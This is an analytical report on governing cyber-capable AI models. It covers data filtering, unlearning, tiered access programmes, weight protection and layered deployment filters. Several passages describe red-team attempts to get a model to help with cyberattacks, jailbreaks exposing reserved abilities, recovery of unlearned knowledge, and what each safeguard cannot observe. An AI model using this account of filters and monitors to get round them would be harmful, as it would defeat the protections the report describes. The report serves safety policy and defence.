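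Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to limit the cyber capability of Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026. Beam's developers say they excluded exploit collections, malware source code and "operational tradecraft", and added refusal training for cyber requests. But the filters they describe using before the first stage of training target duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and they leave filters for particular harms for future models. It is therefore hard to tell how thoroughly they removed the attack material.

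Reflection AI tested Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, allowing up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. Most of the other models compared solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, yet Beam had the second-highest score on the 14 hard ones, where no model solved more than six. This is odd if Beam lacks attack knowledge, which should matter most on the hard challenges. Its failures on the easy ones might be better explained by refusals or by the harness, which the developers had not tuned for security work.

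In a separate test by Irregular, Beam's average success rate on short tasks ranged from 43 to 60 per cent depending on the type of task, but it completed none of the longer attack scenarios. In Reflection AI's comparison, Beam did better than every other Western open-weight model and worse than the leading open-weight models. Excluding attack material from the training data evidently did not leave it far behind its peers. Reflection AI rates Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", meaning it does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders compared with similar open models. Beam could earn that rating even if the exclusion had no effect, and the company reports no results for a version trained on the excluded material.

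Tests by the company Gray Swan provided further evidence that much of the knowledge survived. Its automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario to get Beam to help with cyberattacks, and a grader checked the answers for details such as working commands. Few attempts succeeded, but at least one did in most scenarios. Once Beam stopped refusing, it could often provide information that its developers had tried to keep out of its training.

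Anyone can download Beam's weights and train it on the missing material. No one knows how much training this would take, but evidence from biology is encouraging. In the Deep Ignorance experiments of 2025, researchers trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. That weakness matters more for hacking, because an agent with internet access can look up an exploit guide during an attack. Hacking also depends less on rare facts, since an agent can try something, read the error message and try again.

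### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. The developer assembles one set of text the model should forget and another it should retain. Further training makes the model perform badly on the first set while preserving its behaviour on the second. Some methods degrade performance on the first set by scrambling the model's internal representation of the subject. If this works, the model's score on dangerous questions falls to the level of guessing and its other scores stay the same.

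"The WMDP Benchmark", a 2024 paper, introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge and used unlearning to cut a small model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 44 to 28 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one percentage point. Later that year, other researchers treated models with the same method and then recovered most of the hazardous knowledge by training them on just ten unrelated examples, which showed that unlearning had made the knowledge harder to reach but had left it in the weights.

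These experiments are of limited use for judging agents that can take over a simulated company network. A model could do badly on a quiz about hacking and still work out an attack by experimenting on its target. Zhuo and colleagues see a similar problem with editing a model's internal representations, which overlaps with unlearning. They argue that a small change of context can defeat such an edit, and that an agent's behaviour develops over a long interaction rather than depending on one internal state that a developer can adjust.

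Unlearning is still largely experimental. A convincing demonstration would have to remove an agent's ability to complete cyber ranges without ruining its ability to program. Skilled people would then have to try and fail to restore the cyber ability through further training.

### Leaving attack tasks out of reinforcement learning

After training a model on text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this method suits hacking well because an exploit either works or does not. Cyber ranges can provide the tasks and score the attempts, and a model may discover strategies that no human has written down.

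A developer can leave offensive cyber tasks out of training and use only other work, such as software engineering and mathematics. This withholds practice rather than removing abilities the model already has, so success is measured by how far the model lags behind an otherwise equally capable one that did practise. Anyone who has the weights can train the model on these tasks later, and automatic scoring makes this easier. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the ability is more likely to return in the developer's own next model.

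Anthropic has gone further than leaving tasks out. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, the week after announcing limited access to Mythos Preview, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement does not explain how. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent, compared with 73.8 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 83.1 for Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged its cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

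A drop of 0.7 points is tiny, but Opus 4.7 was notably better than its predecessor at software engineering, so one might have expected its cyber score to rise. The experiment may have cancelled out that rise, or it may have done very little and CyberGym happened not to reflect the model's other improvements. The ten-point gap to Mythos Preview doesn't show which explanation is right, since Mythos Preview was a more capable model in general.

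Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally kept cyber tasks out of the training of its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but that Opus 5 still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives the results below, from tests with safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 is the stronger model Anthropic uses for comparison.

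| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets on which the model at least triggered a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate on multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

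In OSS-Fuzz, the model looks for unknown flaws in about 830 parts of open-source programs and tries to exploit any it finds. In the Firefox test and ExploitBench, the model is given known flaws, so these tests mainly measure skill at writing exploits. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but further behind at exploiting them, by a margin that varied widely between tests.

AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 and judged them similar to Mythos 5 in cyber ability. They completed one of its test ranges, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a newer range with some basic defences, they got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. AISI builds its ranges around common security problems such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker has less need to write difficult exploits. This may be why the weakness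 that Anthropic measured made so little difference there.

### Whether attack skill is a by-product of general ability

Many researchers doubt that a developer can remove attack skill without also removing much useful ability. Zhuo and colleagues make this case against data filtering, arguing that many attacks depend on reasoning about how a system works, inferring where it might fail, and writing code to test the idea, rather than on remembered exploit code. A good programmer does all of this when debugging. Filtering is especially unlikely to help with obscure software that never appeared in the training data, because a model attacking it has to reason from scratch. The developer also has to find every harmful document, while the attacker needs only an occasional success.

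Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5. This is strong evidence that models become better at hacking as they become better programmers, and developers should expect this even if they avoid teaching their models to hack.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, yet it produced far fewer working exploits for Firefox. This suggests that attack skill is not only a by-product of general ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of Opus 5's difficulty in chaining exploits together to its lack of cyber training. That seems plausible, though the two models may differ in other relevant ways, and Anthropic reports no results for a version of Opus 5 that had the training.

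Zhuo and colleagues also concede that expert hacking agents may be harder to build than other agents, because good data on complex attacks is scarce and models have had little practice with specialist tools such as fuzzers. They expect that finding zero-days will require training in cyber environments. This is in tension with their argument, because if expert skill requires special training, a developer can hold some of it back by not providing that training.

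Defenders of selective reduction can therefore reply that it only has to increase the effort misuse takes, not make a model harmless. Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of the increase. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 averaged 1.9 attempts per working exploit (250 / 131) and Mythos 5 averaged 1.1 (250 / 221), so an attacker using Opus 5 would need about 1.7 times as many attempts. The ratio is 1.3 on ExploitBench and about 3 on OSS-Fuzz, although the OSS-Fuzz figure is based on only 4 successes for Opus 5 and 13 for Mythos 5.

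These factors are too small to stop the attackers who most worry Zhuo and colleagues, since those attackers can succeed overall even if they fail on most of their targets. A factor of two or three could matter more to an attacker who has one well-defended target and may be caught after a failed attempt. Limiting capability would also matter if the weaker model could never complete a necessary step, because more attempts would not help.

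Opus 5 was the best model on several programming benchmarks when Anthropic released it, so leaving cyber tasks out of its training did no obvious damage to its useful abilities. That is a good reason to leave them out of a model meant for general use. It does not show that a developer could also remove the skill of finding flaws without making the model a worse programmer, because Opus 5 has nearly as much of that skill as Mythos 5. Programmers and defenders both need it. Anthropic still gave Opus 5 filters resembling those on Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, because Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and sometimes close to Mythos 5.

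### Capability tiers and defensive-only models

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that developers should stop trying to keep every model from learning attacks, and should instead train some models to hack while controlling where each version may run. Under their proposal, a developer saves versions of an attack model as it improves, runs a standard set of attack tests on each, and assigns each to a tier that determines who may receive it and in what environment it may run. The strongest attack models would stay inside cyber ranges that closely copy real systems, with strict limits on network connections and tools. The range would record every tool call and every failure in a log that nobody can secretly alter.

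The attack model finds a vulnerability and confirms it is real. The developer uses the record of that work to produce proposed patches and tests that check whether the flaw has returned, and to train separate defensive models. These models would specialise in detecting flaws, explaining their causes and repairing them. Zhuo and colleagues believe developers could release these defensive models safely.

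The tiers depend on tests that keep up with the models. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed 28.9 per cent as the best score on CyberGym. By July, Anthropic had dropped the benchmark because the best models were at or near the maximum score. A developer would therefore have to retest old versions as harnesses improve and replace tests that have become too easy. The proposal also does not set the scores that separate the tiers, so developers would have to make the same judgements about thresholds as they do now.

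Zhuo and colleagues report no experiment showing that a defensive-only model can be made. A model trained to imitate others may not inherit the exact mix of traits its developer wants. Reflection AI trained Beam to combine what two specialised models had learned, one for general ability and one for safety. During that step, the rate at which Beam refused harmful requests fell by 4.4 per cent in relative terms, while the rate at which it answered harmless ones rose by 9.9 per cent. A defensive model might likewise pick up some attack skill from the records it learns from. Its developer would have to test it on writing exploits as well as on repairs, and repeat the test after deliberate retraining if it planned to publish the weights.

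A defensive model can also help an attacker without writing an exploit. If it locates a flaw in somebody else's software, the attacker can give the location to another model. Even a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Each ExploitBench task provides a vulnerable program and its patch, and Opus 5 often built a complete exploit from them. Defenders benefit from a defensive model only if they install patches before attackers can use them, so they need to receive the model's findings first.

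## Deciding who may use a cyber-capable model

Once a developer has trained a model that can attack real systems, the main tool of capability governance is deciding who may use it. Restricting access works only while the developer keeps the weights private, and it loses much of its value once another company offers a similar model to anyone who asks. It therefore gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on how many flaws they fix in that time.

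### Three approaches to differential access

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described three approaches to differential access, with stricter approaches for models with greater cyber ability. A developer that promotes access makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example through early access or subsidies. This suits modest abilities, especially those that open-weight models already have. A developer that manages access checks who its users are and controls which abilities each can use. Under the strictest approach, deny by default, the developer admits only a few defenders, vets them thoroughly and monitors them continuously. The Institute recommends this for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give users an advantage comparable to a state's.

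The developer also considers each defender's maturity, meaning how securely it could use the model, and its criticality, meaning how much other people depend on the defender. Defenders generally need to be more mature to use more capable models. A big maker of network equipment would probably be both mature and critical enough to qualify. A small town's water company is a harder case, because many people depend on it but it may have nobody who can keep the account safe. Developers can help such organisations indirectly, by giving the model to a security company that works for them or by building a weaker tool from the model. In the most restrictive of the Institute's examples, an operator such as a government is the only user of the model and tests other organisations' defences with it.

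The Institute offers these as considerations rather than fixed rules, so two developers with similar models could reasonably choose different approaches, as Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to do in April 2026.

### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and shared it with more than 40 selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic later put the number of initial partners at about 50. On 2 June it said it was adding about 150 more from over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.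 Anthropic chose organisations that many others depend on, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic argued for narrow access in its progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a cyber-capable model and perhaps causing severe harm. It also said that other companies would soon have similar models and might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic therefore wanted the organisations behind the most widely used software to find its flaws first, since fixing that software also protects everyone who relies on it.

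OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and expanded it a week after Glasswing's launch. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company would extend the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that individuals could verify their identity on a website, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative. Both routes gave access to existing models that refused fewer security requests.

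People who gave further proof that they were defenders could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave the model to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

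OpenAI argued for broad access on the grounds that risk depends on the user and the purpose as well as the model. Attackers were already experimenting with AI, and better harnesses were getting more out of existing models, so safeguards could not be put off until models reached a single future threshold. The company preferred objective criteria such as identity checks, and thought it wrong to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

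Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's thousands of users with Anthropic's roughly 40 organisations. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the companies, because they were releasing different models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High and believed its safeguards were good enough for wide use, whereas Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were adequate for Mythos Preview. OpenAI also became selective when releasing Astra, which it had rated Critical. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

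Anthropic moved the other way, and by October 2026 even individuals could apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had already described the two companies as converging on selective access. It also pointed out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, so AI companies now influence which security firms can compete.

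| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First restricted release in April 2026 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| How users got in | Anthropic selected organisations | Users applied and proved who they were |
| Numbers admitted | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more announced in June | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned in April; "thousands" of members reported in November |
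| Flaws found | More than 10,000 serious ones by Anthropic and its partners by 22 May | At least 81 in Firefox and 948 in the Linux kernel, in work reported in November |
| Flaws fixed | 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported by 22 May | More than 3,000 serious ones by April, with help from the tool Codex Security |

The last row does not show that OpenAI's approach is better. Anthropic's figure covers repairs by outside maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had been sent its reports. Codex Security monitors a codebase and proposes fixes, so its users can often make the repair themselves. Anthropic's similar product, Claude Security, helped customers patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes that speed mainly to the companies fixing their own code.

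### What a higher tier allows

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how access tiers work with two requests. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something defensive, such as a scanner for the vulnerable version. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. In the second, the user asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses even for a verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, prepares the attack and demonstrates it on a test service.

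OpenAI relies on what it learned about the user beforehand, limits on approved uses, and monitoring, because nothing in the second request proves that the user has permission to attack the website.

In August 2026 OpenAI divided access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Red, answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login, while the version in Blue answered 2 per cent and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5 per cent. The previous cyber model answered 57.3 per cent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

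Blue membership therefore makes almost no difference to this kind of work, even though Axios says Blue's model has no system-level cyber guardrails. The remaining refusals presumably come from the model's training. But the test used requests that OpenAI largely reserves for Red, so it provides little evidence of how useful Blue is for reviewing code or responding to an incident.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

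In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) redirected requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to Glasswing partners. A US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily in June, but the arrangement continues with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms.

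The split lets ordinary programmers use Anthropic's best model while only vetted defenders get its full attack ability. Anthropic can also change what a customer may do without training another model. But the split makes the public version more dependent on its filters. While Mythos Preview was available only through Glasswing, an outsider had to get an approved account before trying to misuse the model. Anybody can open an account to use Fable, and a successful jailbreak could expose some of the ability that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users.

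OpenAI trains separate cyber models. At first these differed from its general models mostly in what they were allowed to do, and OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. This changed with GPT-6 Cyber, which the company released to some Red customers in November. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Someone who jailbreaks Astra would still lack whatever GPT-6 Cyber gained from its extra training. Separate training can therefore make a tier more secure than a filter alone can, although the developer then has another dangerous set of weights to protect.

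### An application, step by step

A small penetration-testing firm that wants to use Anthropic's models for its work would apply through the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The scheme now covers the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

An administrator applies for the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also provides a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. These checks make it harder to apply under a false name, but they don't show what an applicant intends to do with the model.

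The firm then describes its work and how it will use Claude. Approval at any tier covers security work on the firm's own systems. Work for clients needs a separate approval, which is especially important for penetration testers. The firm can offer a managed service, in which its staff run the model and review the results, and the client receives finished reports without prompting the model.

Anthropic next decides which of three tiers the firm qualifies for.

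| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

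To get Red Team Access, a testing firm normally needs a recognised credential, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been in business for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and has recent client work. If a firm qualifies only for Defense Access, it gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

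Anthropic can also refuse applicants whose identity is genuine. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company considers whether someone might divert the model's abilities or force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

The applicant must also attest to its own security. For Defense Access, it must attest that it uses multi-factor login and that, at least every seven days, it replaces the keys that let software use the model. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require a login method that resists phishing and will ban long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. After approval, the firm's administrator assigns the permission to a separate workspace and adds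 the testers. If the firm exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

Once the work begins, Anthropic retains Mythos data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from data retention for its strongest models can keep that exemption, which leaves Anthropic with less evidence if an employee or intruder misuses one of their accounts. The company plans to run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI has a similar problem, and warns that it may limit access to its permissive models where it cannot see how people use them.

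No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees policy violations. A firm that loses access can no longer use the model, but it keeps any exploit it has already saved. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Use inside the customer's organisation

A developer approves an organisation, but the organisation's employees use the model, and so can intruders who have taken over their accounts. Much of the protection therefore depends on the customer's own security. OpenAI began requiring stronger account security from individual users of its most permissive models on 1 June 2026. It allowed organisations to attest that their login systems already resisted phishing, but the reliability of an attestation depends on the organisation that makes it.

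Restricting a model to a small group may not keep outsiders from accessing it. The AI news site VKTR ran a headline saying that an unauthorised group had reportedly accessed "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI" days after its launch. The model was presumably Mythos Preview, which was restricted to a few dozen carefully chosen organisations.

Another solution is to give customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model. It began using Mythos 5 to run scans in Claude Security, so business customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot tell the model to write an exploit. It is also working with security companies to put the model behind tools that perform a fixed task.

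This works well for the water company, which can benefit from a strong model without guarding access to it. It also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account. But the scan results can still help an attacker. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but anyone can put a copy of an open-source project in their own repository. Anthropic would need a way to tell a maintainer from an attacker who has copied the same code.

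### The cost to small defenders

Jaya Baloo, a senior executive at the security company Aisle, thinks that restricting access to cyber-capable models hurts defenders more than attackers. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she first gives the best case for restrictions. States already have skilled hackers, but a capable model could let many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Restrictions might slow that spread and make it more expensive, even if they cannot stop the most determined attackers.

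Baloo objects that attackers and defenders do not start from equal positions. Defenders are short of time and staff and have to get budgets approved, while attackers face few such limits. Both need similar abilities, because a security team has to understand an attack to judge how urgent a flaw is. She compares the restrictions to the export controls on cryptography in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. Large companies can make up for lost access by hiring people, but small companies and public bodies may have no substitute, and much of the world's software depends on small teams.

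Anthropic's own figures partly support this. When it was expanding Glasswing to about 200 organisations, it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber abilities. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, also reports that some researchers feel the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

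The objection has become weaker since April. An open-source maintainer can now apply for Defense Access on a paid personal plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Small organisations can also get help through managed services. Red Team Access remains much harder for them to get because they need formal evidence of expertise and the staff to run a secure environment. Baloo draws a historical comparison with export controls on cryptography but does not measure who lost more, and those controls differ from a programme that deliberately gives defenders better tools than the public gets. Her argument is most persuasive against restrictions that have no quick route for small applicants.

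She wants policymakers to ask whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. This is a better question than whether a tool could help an attacker at all, since almost any tool could. But the balance can change as defenders fix vulnerabilities, so it may make sense to restrict a model for six months and then release it.

### Protecting the weights

None of these tiers restrains someone who has stolen the model's weights. A thief can run the model and train away its refusals on other computers, where the developer can't see the requests or cut off access.

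The weights of a large model are files, and developers make many copies of them. They save checkpoints during training and later load the finished model onto the servers that handle customer requests. Some employees need access to these copies, and so do the automated systems that train, test and run the model. In 2024, the research institute RAND counted 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that handles the weights.

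Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among the measures OpenAI added to protect Astra. A stolen checkpoint that is encrypted is useless without the key, so the developer must store keys separately and limit who can use them. Encryption protects a running model less well, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights before using them.

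A developer can also limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second. Copying them out would take about eleven and a half days, during which the security team might notice. Answers to customers are mostly text and take up far less space, so the limit need not slow them much. The limit doesn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a storage device, so the developer also needs physical security and a rule that no one can copy the weights alone.

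Deciding who may use a model can be harder when the model is cyber-capable than when it is dangerous in other ways. A model that can find flaws in hardened systems could help an attacker break into the developer's own network, and the developer may have to run it on machines near where its weights are stored. Developers therefore have good reason to use such a model to search their own systems for flaws before they give it to customers.

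### Rivals, open weights and distillation

Even perfect security at one company would protect only that company's model. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was already close, as GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones had shown in April. But OpenAI also restricted its most permissive version, so attackers did not automatically gain a model they could use freely.

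Open-weight models are a better measure of when a restriction stops working, because nobody can withdraw access to them. The NCSC estimates that they lag by 4 to 6 months. A lag of that length after Astra's release in September would mean an open-weight equivalent between January and March 2027, though the NCSC's forecast gives only the year. The lag in cyberattack ability may also differ from the lag in general ability, because developers train their models on cyber tasks to different degrees.

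Baloo says open-weight models help both sides, because defenders can also run them on their own terms. She advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries already have capable models. That is sensible for a company planning its defences, even if some attackers turn out not to have them.

Distillation can shorten the lag. A competitor sends a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires accounts with the developer, but not the strong model's weights. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities in this way, and it gave Fable 5 a classifier that redirects suspected attempts to Opus 4.8. Blocking answers about hacking does not fully solve the problem. Attack skill partly follows from general programming skill, so a competitor can get a better hacking model by training on answers about ordinary programming.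 In its statement, Anthropic does not say how much of a model's cyber ability survives distillation, so it is hard to say how long the classifier delays competitors.

### How much defenders can repair in the time

In August OpenAI described its aim in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) as getting strong models to trusted defenders before attackers use such abilities at scale. A simple illustration gives an idea of what a few months are worth. Suppose restricted access lets defenders find 1,000 flaws that attackers cannot yet find, and that defenders fix a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws each month. After *t* months, the number left is

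1,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*

If defenders fix 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, 614 are left after three months and 377 after six. The table compares this with two less favourable cases.

| Speed of repair | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a month | 614 | 377 | 142 |
| 15% a month, starting after a two-month delay | 850 | 522 | 197 |
| 2% a month | 941 | 886 | 785 |

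With a six-month lead, defenders can remove well over half of the flaws at 15 per cent but only about a ninth at 2 per cent, which leaves nearly 900 that attackers with an equally good model could still find.

Project Glasswing provides evidence for both rates. By 22 May, a month and a half after its launch, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. These reports covered only a fraction of what the model had found. It had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as serious. Outside experts and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 62.4 per cent as serious, which suggests a total of nearly 3,900. The 75 repairs are about 2 per cent of that. The larger total is more relevant to how much time defenders gain, because another strong model could find a flaw whether or not Anthropic had reported it.

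In a security mailing list post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) noted that by the same date Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, including less serious ones, across 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. Anthropic gave several reasons for so few patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many had received their reports only recently. Some patches appear without an announcement, so Anthropic may have missed them. It also admitted that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

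The share of findings fixed remained low over the next few months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. Only 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not explain the discrepancy. Even the higher figure is less than 2 per cent of the findings, over several months rather than one.

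Some of those findings were probably never dangerous. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries from the ledger, more than it marked as fixed. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he also calls tools like Claude extremely useful for finding them. The security expert Schneier (2026) was more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He disputed the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, found the tiny number of patches odd, and objected that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to check. If many findings are false or trivial, defenders have made more progress on the important ones than the share of all findings patched suggests.

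The figures also leave out much of what Glasswing's partners did with their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A well-staffed company that controls its own code can work much faster than a volunteer who receives a report from outside. The time gained by restricting access therefore benefits organisations like Mozilla most and small open-source projects least, unless somebody helps those projects with repairs.

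Anthropic created a fund in August with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in the Linux kernel and prepare patches for 948 potential issues, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA. The same article cites CyberScoop as saying that the owners had patched everything the model found. Maintainers can review a finished patch faster than they can write one, but they still have to check that it works and breaks nothing else.

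Users then have to install the patch before attackers can learn from it. Anthropic therefore advises software makers to release fixes faster and to be more persistent in getting users of vulnerable versions to update.

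## Filters on deployed models, and how they differ from capability governance

Most people who use a cyber-capable model never apply for special access, so developers depend on deployment filters to stop them from misusing it. Filters control how much of the model's ability a particular user can access, without changing the ability itself. Developers run several in sequence because each uses different information.

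### The path of a request

The table follows a request for a working exploit through the filters of a typical hosted model, in the order it meets them.

| Filter | What it observes | What it can do | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | The user's verified identity and past conduct | Make the later filters stricter or looser | Whether someone has stolen the account |
| Input classifier | The text of the request | Block it, or send it to a weaker model or a closer check | What the model would answer |
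| Trained refusal | The whole conversation, including files and tool results | Decline, or give a safer answer | The user's other conversations |
| Activation classifier | Patterns inside the model as it writes | Pause the answer for a check | Who will use the answer, and why |
| Output classifier | The answer itself | Withhold it | What the user will combine it with |
| Later review | Many requests over days or weeks | Restrict or ban the account | Work done with other companies' models |

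OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, more cautious refusal boundary that OpenAI trained into Astra and switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. With this boundary on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use security work it would otherwise help with.

OpenAI's input and output classifiers work in two stages. A fast classifier checks every conversation only for whether it touches on cybersecurity or on biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model trained to apply OpenAI's policies determines what kind of threat the answer poses and blocks the most dangerous answers. This model also blocks some answers that Astra itself would not refuse to give, such as help with chained exploits for users outside the trusted access programme.

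Activation classifiers read the numbers that pass through a model's network while it writes, to detect patterns that tend to appear when the model is about to produce harmful text. When a classifier detects one, the answer pauses on the user's screen while another system checks it, and then the answer either continues or ends. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because the patterns differ.

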